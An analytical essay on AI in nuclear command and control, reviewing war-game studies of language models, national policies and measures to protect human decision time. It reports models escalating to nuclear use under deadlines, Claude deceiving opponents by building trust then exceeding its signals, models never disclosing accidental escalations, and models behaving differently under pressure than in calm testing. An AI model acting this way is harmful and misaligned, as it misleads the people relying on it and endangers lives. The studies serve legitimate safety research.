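According to a joint report by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the stock market. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined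 holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

Each program followed its instructions, but together they produced a collapse that no one had intended. Lin describes how something similar might begin in war. A country authorizes AI to make nonnuclear attacks on satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. The enemy's leaders may think a nuclear attack is coming if those satellites also support their nuclear forces. If the enemy has automated its response, the two systems could go through several rounds of attack and response before a senior officer understands what is happening. Six rounds would take three hours if people needed half an hour to approve each one, but a minute if software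 needed ten seconds.

In some ways, war would be more dangerous than the market. No authority can pause two armed forces at once the way the exchange could pause trading for everyone, and nobody can undo the destruction of a satellite the way regulators and exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades afterward. Rival militaries also hide how their software behaves. AI Frontiers expects their AI systems to meet for the first time in a real confrontation, before either side has been able to test them together.

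In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trade takes a fraction of a second, but ships, aircraft and most missiles need minutes or hours to reach their targets, and each side has a limited number of weapons in position. Only cyberattacks and electronic jamming are nearly as fast as trading. The trading programs also had authority to buy and sell without human approval, whereas a conventional system that escalated would still have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. A flash war is therefore more plausible as a fast route into a nuclear crisis than as a nuclear war fought by machines. Leaders would then have to decide whether to launch while knowing little about how the fighting had started, and perhaps without some of their satellites.

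Militaries are working toward some of the necessary technology. Probasco and colleagues found a Chinese request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Hays describes an American effort to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces so that they can act faster than an enemy can decide. Neither example shows that a military has let software escalate a conflict without human approval.

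### What the United States, China and Russia are using

Governments keep most details of nuclear command secret. Lin wrote in 2025 that the public did not know how any country used AI in nuclear command for any specific purpose. That September, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, but he considered its use in related systems almost certain.

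*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), by the defense analysts Scharre and Depp, is the best recent account of American priorities. They wrote in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work continued on some nuclear uses, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The Pentagon had also used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Hays had reported in January that the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

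American plans go further. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for an AI-aided joint command network includes connecting nuclear command to that network. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Cotton's successor, Correll, predicts a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI in areas including sensing, planning and command. These are statements of intent and do not show that AI is already interpreting nuclear warnings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear weapons enterprise. Its conclusion about nuclear operations is partly an inference, because the wars it cites, in Ukraine and Iran, are conventional.

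For China, the main public evidence is a study by Probasco and colleagues, which Singer cites in AI Frontiers. It covers requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and describes none for AI to make nuclear decisions. But many of the requests were for small, experimental projects and were aimed at companies that had not worked with the military before. China would be unlikely to look for nuclear command software this way. The lack of nuclear requests is still some evidence that the military was not seeking such AI, because it was surprisingly open about other sensitive projects, including ways to track satellites. However, it is weak evidence about classified work, and the requests that researchers did find do not show that the military received working systems.

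The evidence for Russia is thinner. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* quotes a Russian account in which equipment detected a missile launch, but personnel analyzed its flight and made the final decision on whether the warning was valid. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a long effort to automate the command of forces and weapons, and concludes that Russia applies AI selectively, where it helps on the battlefield. Neither source establishes that Russia has used AI to speed up nuclear warning, though its interest in launch on warning and its history with Perimeter might suggest that it would.

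## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No government has said that it asks a language model whether to use nuclear weapons, so nobody has a record of how one advises in a real crisis. Researchers instead put models in simulated crises and record the models' choices.

Much of this research starts from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). They had five language models run eight invented nations in three scenarios. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), most models escalated and some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern.

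The same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in the same war game about a US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices. The comparison is direct, but the game had no nuclear options.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set models against each other in longer simulated nuclear crises. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

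Payne loosely based the two sides, State Alpha and State Beta, on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more warheads and better technology, and Beta had a much larger army. The models also received character sketches of the leaders they were playing. Alpha's president was young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak, while Beta's premier was cunning and hard to predict.

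| Scenario | Deadline | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies will desert a leader who backs down |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | A rising state challenges a declining one |
| Resources | 15 turns | Whoever holds more territory at the end gets all the minerals |
| First strike | 15 turns | The enemy seems about to launch, and whoever strikes first will probably survive |
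| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat will destroy the government |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Nuclear forces face each other over a vital territory |

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne scored each action, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

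| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion and threats against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
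| 1000 | All-out nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

The next table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. It counts a model's game against itself twice.

| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out attacks occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose one, the only time a model did so in about 650 choices across the tournament. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by giving any nuclear action, even a signal, a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out attacks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as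 likely to occur by accident*, objects to Payne's remark that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far. It adds that both games ended at once, so the model had no chance to respond to the accident.

### What the 95 percent figure counts

Many news outlets reported that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the war games. The figure refers to the 20 of 21 games in which at least one side took an action scored 450 or more. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling.

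Payne labels this threshold "tactical use," but it also includes the two threats of all-out attack, at 850 and 950, in which no weapon explodes. He notes three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Fewer than 20 games could therefore have included an actual nuclear strike.

The same paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games. The two figures have caused confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signaling in its headline but quotes Payne on tactical use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports at least one tactical detonation in 20 games, a stronger claim than the threshold supports. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*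 puts tactical use at about 75 percent and mentions no deliberate all-out attack. Both points conflict with the paper. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time," but the figure is a share of games, and most moves in those games were not nuclear strikes.

### Did a deadline change the models' behavior?

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the games with a deadline, while the average actions of Claude and Gemini hardly changed.

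| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: games in which it reached 450 or more | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: average score of its actions | 78 | 200 |
| Claude: average score of its actions | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini: average score of its actions | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

If the two sets of games were alike, GPT-5.2's nine crossings of the 450 threshold would split this unevenly only about 3 times in 1,000. But the sets differed in more than the deadline. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and in two of the four deadline scenarios, the models were told that their country or government might not survive.

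The resources scenario is the best evidence that the deadline itself mattered, because the stakes were lower. Behind on the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and used a tactical nuclear weapon, which won it the game. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline was enforced, but he gives no figures.

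This result supports the launch-decision analogy. The same model was restrained when it could safely wait and used nuclear weapons when waiting meant defeat. However, the deadline did not reproduce a president's lack of time to think, because it limited the number of turns, not the time for each one. It gave the model more to lose by waiting but added no stress or fatigue, so it tested only part of the pressure people would face.

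The finding also matters for the risk of rogue AI, because a developer could test a model in calm conditions, find it cautious and miss how it behaves under pressure.

### Bluffs and accidents

Payne found that the models often misled their opponents. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but when it took more serious actions, it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 percent of the time. This shows that a model can deceive by building trust and then breaking it, like the rogue AI of the first picture. It is only weak evidence that the model would deceive its own developers, because the game asked for a public signal and a private action, and Claude was misleading an enemy in a role that allowed bluffing.

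The accidents fit the analogy with Cold War launch decisions better. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponents, but none ever did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, as a frightened government might after a real accident.

### Rules that reward escalation

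Payne's rules strongly rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules counted military losses but not civilian deaths. Even an all-out nuclear attack could win the game, unless the other side launched one on the same turn.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, and only 7 percent of choices returned forces to their starting positions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming," but some of it may be good play. Wiener had warned about war games that reward the wrong thing, and a model that gave ground under these rules would usually lose. The models could not see the scores, but they could see territory change hands.

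The models faced even more pressure in the first-strike scenario, where they were told that an enemy attack might come within hours, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the earlier calculation, this makes p high and a/b low, so striking first has the lower expected loss. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one such game. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because its intelligence about the enemy had "significant gaps." A model can question a frightening premise, but Payne ran too few games to show how reliably models do this.

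In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw less escalation under looser rules. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The models held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

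League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. They suspect the goals a game sets, while the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training texts full of coercive strategy. To test this, League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario, varying only whether it receives a goal and whether it chooses from a list. If they are right about goals, part of the danger comes from the instructions people give, which would be closer to Wiener's war machine than to rogue AI.

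### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play a game. Each prompt described a situation, named a country and told the model to advise it by choosing from a short list of options. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control, other countries' nuclear programs and whether to build nuclear weapons. They changed the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers.

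The table shows the escalation results. The remaining answers were threats or uses of conventional force.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.5% | 9.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55.4% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8% | 11.3% | 1.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.4% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 15.1% | Under 0.01% |
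| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 | 45.2% | 14.6% | 0.9% |

The models' recommendations varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but in under 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

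Sentences added to the prompt had less effect. When they warned that the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, nuclear recommendations rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

A model that was cautious in a crisis was not always cooperative elsewhere. Gemini recommended not escalating more often than any other model did, but it rejected arms control in 69 percent of its answers. All eight models almost always advised against building nuclear weapons.

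### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that models threaten nuclear use or all-out nuclear war far more often than they follow through, and that models differ greatly. The researchers disagree about the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against any use of nuclear weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne calls the models "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold. Jensen and colleagues consider the low rates of nuclear use in their study consistent with the taboo.

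Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games with at least one crossing, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If a model picked nuclear use 2 percent of the time and each choice were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 percent.

This cannot explain the results for GPT-5.2, which both studies tested. The model almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but it reached Payne's threshold in every deadline game. The difference is probably due to the setting, since its advice in the benchmark was a single recommendation that had no consequences, while in Payne's game it played a leader who lost territory by holding back as an opponent escalated. This suggests that a model's behavior in one setting is a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

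Neither study included human players, yet Singer accepts as accurate a New York Post headline that called AI models more willing than people to start a nuclear war. In the blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, skyresearch rightly objects that Payne's study cannot support this comparison. People in simulations are not reliably restrained either, since two-thirds of Weiner and Kütt's participants launched nuclear weapons. Their scenario was different, so this result does not show that models are safer, but it is a reason to doubt the headline.

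### Are the models playing a story?

The models may have treated Payne's crises as fiction. Alpha's president and Beta's premier strongly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and a model trained on Cold War histories and thrillers may simply continue a familiar plot. League and Dawson saw a similar pattern in their Napoleonic war games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

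Payne answers that all three models received the same profiles and played both sides, yet behaved very differently, so the profiles did not determine the results. But a model might choose differently when advising a real government, because each model could have been writing its own version of the story. Jensen and colleagues used real countries, but they too invented the events.

### Advice to a real leader

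Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control. The games are therefore more useful as evidence about the advice models might give. Singer doubts that a leader would blindly follow a machine's advice, but the leader's staff might use a model to prepare what the leader reads. Automation bias could make the staff less likely to question the model's work.

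The benchmark's consistency results are the most worrying for this use. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a nonnuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same question and bring a president opposite advice. An officer who already favored a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

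Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency alone would not make a model a safe adviser. Inconsistent advice is an ordinary defect and does not suggest a hostile machine with its own plan. Staff could discover it by asking again and comparing the answers, if the crisis left them time.

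## Measures meant to protect the time to decide

Governments have responded to AI in nuclear command mainly by promising that a person will make the final decision. Other proposals would give that person more time, provide better evidence for judging a warning, or slow the escalation of a war. Most of these proposals predate the current interest in AI.

### Promises of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table quotes the main words of that promise and of later statements. Most of the quotations come from *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group.

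| Date | Who | Main words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | France, the UK and the US | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision | Information and execution |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| December 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
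| May 2026 | US report on the treaty | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution |
| May 2026 | Russian report on the treaty | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the US treasury secretary | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Major military operations, with no mention of nuclear weapons |

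The 2022 wording is broader than Biden and Xi's statement because it covers the information that reaches a leader, not only the decision. Under Biden and Xi's statement, AI could interpret the warning, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options, as long as a person made the choice.

In Section 1638 of the defense act for 2025, Congress addressed how a nuclear launch decision is carried out. It also welcomed AI that could make early-warning networks more secure, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while a person keeps the final authority.

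The 2026 understanding is the vaguest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said people should be involved in any military decisions "that SI makes," where SI stands for "super intelligence," the administration's term. Taken literally, this would let a machine decide as long as a person took some part, though an interview remark may not warrant such a close reading. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

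None of these promises would clearly have ruled out Perimeter, the Soviet system for automatic retaliation, because in most accounts duty officers took the last step. Supporters of an American dead hand could argue that it also respects human control, since the president would choose the responses in advance. Section 1638 would be a bigger obstacle, because the machine would carry out the president's choice without further human action.

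The promises also don't specify how much time or information the person must have. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if the system needs an operator to select and authorize its targets. An officer who approves a machine's conclusion after two minutes could meet that standard.

Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack. An officer with ten minutes and a separate radar feed might catch the error 90 percent of the time. With two minutes and only the system's summary, the same officer might catch it 10 percent of the time, and so pass on nine times as many false alarms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much under such conditions.

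A government gives up almost nothing by making a promise of this kind, which helps explain why seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made one. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge its arsenal, and North Korea. Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be the least willing to accept a formal agreement, because an automatic trigger is worth more to them.

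China resisted making a public declaration until the Biden meeting, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define the term. In 2024 the commander of Russia's land-based missile force called replacing people in the launch decision "currently impractical," which is weaker than ruling it out.

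Some of the opposition came from countries without nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that officials from these countries feared the principle would make it seem legitimate for people to use nuclear weapons. The United States then dropped the principle from a 2023 declaration on military AI that it wanted other governments to endorse.

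These promises are still worth having because they make it politically harder to build a system that launches by itself. But the nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to implement them, and even a president who kept them all could have only seven minutes to decide.

### More time for the leader

The most direct way to give a president more time is to drop launch on warning. Planners would remove the option from the war plans, and crews would stop practicing it. The president would still hear about a warning, but nobody would ask for an order to fire before the first warhead landed. Waiting would then reveal a false alarm, because if nothing has exploded half an hour after a reported missile launch, there was almost certainly no attack.

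The drawback is that a real attack could destroy the silo missiles before they were launched. Defenders of the option, such as Chambers and colleagues, think the mere possibility of an early launch helps deter an attack. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, disagrees. He argues in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) that nuclear-armed states should move away from plans for prompt retaliation and agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

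Governments are moving toward policies that leave less time to decide. Su and colleagues find that states with launch on warning seem more attached to it than before, and that others may be adopting it. A retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. India promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has begun storing some missiles in sealed canisters that allow crews to fit the warheads in advance. It has also reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy a long-range warning radar.

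A government can also take missiles off alert, or "de-alert" them, by changing the hardware so that nobody can launch them quickly, even on the president's order. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush de-alerted 450 older Minuteman missiles. Technicians disabled the missiles with a switch in each silo and would have had to visit every silo again to reverse this. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded by taking about 500 missiles off alert. Removing the warheads and storing them elsewhere would take longer to reverse, probably days or weeks for a large force.

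The American military's main objection to taking missiles off alert is that a country might have to put them back on alert during a crisis. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy concluded that an enemy could then have a reason to attack before the work was finished. Suppose Red and Blue each need 24 hours to restore their missiles, and Blue starts six hours earlier. Blue would then have missiles ready for six hours while Red had none. This gives each side a reason to start first, much as European governments had with their railway mobilizations in 1914. Either side might also mistake the other's work for preparations to attack.

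The strength of this objection depends on which weapons stay ready. If Red has submarines at sea that can fire, Blue gains little from its six-hour lead, and Red could even leave its silo missiles off alert for the whole crisis. The objection is therefore strong against taking every weapon off alert, especially for Russia, which has relied more than the United States on land-based missiles. It is a weak reason to keep American silo missiles ready to launch within minutes. Some former commanders agree. In 2015 a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, proposed that the United States and Russia take their forces off high alert in stages.

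Both steps are safer for a country whose weapons and command posts would survive an attack. As Horowitz argues, such a country would also be less tempted to automate. But submarines, mobile missiles and protected communications are the most expensive measures discussed here, and AI that finds hidden weapons could reduce their value.

Disarmament advocates object to spending more on nuclear forces. Kimball wants the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to freeze the number of long-range launchers they have. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has an estimated 550, including empty silos. A freeze would be compatible with protecting the time to decide if countries could replace vulnerable launchers with better-hidden ones. Banning such replacements would preserve the pressure to fire early.

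### Better evidence about a warning

Fail-safe reviews look for faults before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. In the United States, a commission led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick carried out a review in the early 1990s, and another review began in 2022.

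AI makes such reviews harder. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaved as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. A machine-learning system may fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and a software update can make last year's review outdated. A thorough review would also have to cover ordinary intelligence software that feeds into nuclear assessments. Few people oppose these reviews in principle, but independent reviewers need access to closely guarded secrets, and officials may not want to publish embarrassing findings.

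Horowitz suggests that rivals could share safety technology that does not make weapons more effective. His model is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. He admits that nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be. Making a rival's warning software more reliable would reduce the danger of a false alarm, but the same techniques might also improve its targeting software.

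Another protection is to keep the sensors independent. Satellite and radar crews could each assess their own data before any AI system merged it, so that one flawed model could not mislead both. This would require duplicate staff and equipment, and commanders who want a single picture quickly might resist the delay. Horowitz also warns that a military that trusts its warning software completely may cut the number of officers on watch. Nobody would then be there to doubt a warning, as Stanislav Petrov did.

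Some alarms are set off by real rocket launches, which advance notice can explain. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile from land or sea, and to say where it would take off and land. Such notice might have prevented the American conference call of March 1980, which followed Soviet training launches from a submarine. It could not have helped with the alarms caused by a faulty chip three months later or by sunlit clouds in Petrov's case, because neither involved a launch.

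Notice of a launch must also reach the crews who monitor early-warning radar, which Norway's notice failed to do in 1995. In 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share warning data. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the project, and the center never opened. Sharing data could also show a rival where a country's sensors are weak.

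Most states, but not China, belong to the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, under which they promise to announce missile and space launches. In *The need for an international law informed code of conduct*, Crawford proposes a similar code of 15 rules for nuclear command and control.

A hotline lets leaders ask about an event they do not understand. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. Washington and Moscow set up a direct teletype link the following year. President Johnson used it during the 1967 Middle East war to explain that American planes were flying toward a damaged US ship, the Liberty, and not into the fighting.

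Hotlines are much less useful once missiles seem to be on their way. If a president asks whether the other side has attacked, an innocent government will say no, but an attacker probably will too. By Bayes' rule, an answer equally likely in both cases should not change the president's estimate. The other leader would have to offer something the president could check, such as the number of missiles launched by accident and where they will land. With seven minutes left, there might not be time to translate and confirm it.

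A direct line between governments helps in a crisis only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The announcement did not define an AI incident, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) said the Chinese statement gave few details. An intelligence report like the one that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship would be a good test of whether the channel covers military mistakes.

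### Stopping machines from escalating

Kimball proposes automatic "firebreaks," which would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approved it. He wants early-warning AI physically separated from the systems that authorize a launch. He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, in peacetime plans or during a war.

Keeping warning software separate from launch authority should require nuclear powers to give up little, since none admits to wanting a machine that can fire by itself. Designers would still have to make sure that a failure of this firebreak could not block a genuine order from the president, which is a new form of the always/never dilemma. The Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear command to a larger AI-aided network also makes separation harder. The firebreak would not stop a president from ordering a launch because the software was wrong.

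The problem is harder for conventional forces, because speed can decide a battle. In the earlier flash-war example, software needed 10 seconds for each round of attack and response, and people needed half an hour. If both sides' systems had to wait for human approval before the third round, the first two would take 20 seconds, and leaders would then have half an hour to find out what was happening. But if only one side paused, the other could complete 180 rounds in that time. Commanders will therefore resist such a limit unless they trust the enemy to obey it too.

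A narrower rule could cover only attacks that threaten an opponent's nuclear warning or command systems. Su and colleagues want states to ensure that drones never carry nuclear weapons and are not used against nuclear infrastructure. A country in Ukraine's position might object. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones, some of them guided by AI, damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia had been using such bombers to attack it, so Ukraine would have had little reason to accept a ban on such attacks.

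Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement," modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The two countries' warships and aircraft had been harassing each other, and some ships had collided. The 1972 agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Ships that followed others had to keep a safe distance, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. Horowitz judges that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, though only mildly.

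In his version, governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that a malfunction would be less likely to look like an attack. If an uncrewed boat rammed a foreign frigate, for example, its owner could quickly report a fault through an agreed channel. The models in Payne's simulated crises never made such a report.

Horowitz acknowledges that the agreement has limits. Sailors can see a ship turn toward them but not whether a person or a program is steering, and a government could blame software for an attack it had ordered. Sharing details might also reveal what a system can do. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, when both sides still want to avoid a fight.

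Rules about behavior would avoid part of this problem. An agreement could require every uncrewed boat to stay a certain distance from foreign warships, and nobody would need to know how it was controlled. Su and colleagues suggest as another model the superpowers' 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. It restricted interference with the other side's command networks, which could be a useful precedent for restricting AI-aided cyberattacks.

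### What a rival could check

| Measure | What another country could verify | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the launch decision | Almost nothing | Declarations by seven states, plus American law |
| Dropping launch on warning | Very little, though it might notice changes in exercises | The United States keeps the option, and Russia appears to |
| Storing warheads away from missiles | A good deal, if inspectors could visit | No US–Russian agreement |
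| Fail-safe reviews | Only what the government publishes | Under way or completed in the United States |
| Independent sensors | Whether the satellites and radars exist, but not how officers use them | Longstanding American practice |
| Launch notification | Whether each launch it detects matches a notice | US–Soviet agreement of 1988 |
| Hotlines | Whether somebody answers | US–Russian link, with a US–Chinese AI channel agreed but few details |
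| Automatic firebreaks | Almost nothing, since programmers can change software quickly | Proposal |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | How vehicles behave, but not who or what controls them | Proposal |

Countries can most easily verify physical objects and visible events, so separate warhead storage and launch announcements are easier to check than promises about software. But inspections have become harder to arrange. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that Washington has not engaged constructively with either Moscow or Beijing since then. He also wants militaries to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. Auditors from a neutral body might see more than a rival's inspectors could, but no nuclear power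 has offered to let them in.

A measure can be useful even if nobody else can verify it. If the United States dropped launch on warning, an American president would be less likely to start a war over a false alarm, whether or not Russian leaders believed the policy had changed. Verification matters more for calming a rival. A promise they could not check would do little to reassure Russian leaders who feared an American first strike, but they might relax if inspectors had seen the warheads in storage.

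## Is the launch decision a better comparison than the rogue machine?

People who prefer the launch decision to the rogue machine may mean that it better describes military AI, better describes the dangers of AI as a whole, or leads to better policy. These claims need separate tests. Someone might believe that hurried people are the main danger when armies use AI and still think the greatest danger overall is an AI system that escapes human control.

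### Singer's case

In AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer defends the launch-decision view of military AI and the policies that go with it. He argues that researchers and officials worry too much about machines launching nuclear weapons, partly because decades of films have made the idea familiar. Funders have spent millions of dollars on studies of it. Singer says the same fear contributed to the 2026 setting of the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe. The clock was set at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. He expects leaders to keep the launch decision for themselves, so he would rather study how arms racing, miscalculation and speed could lead people into war.

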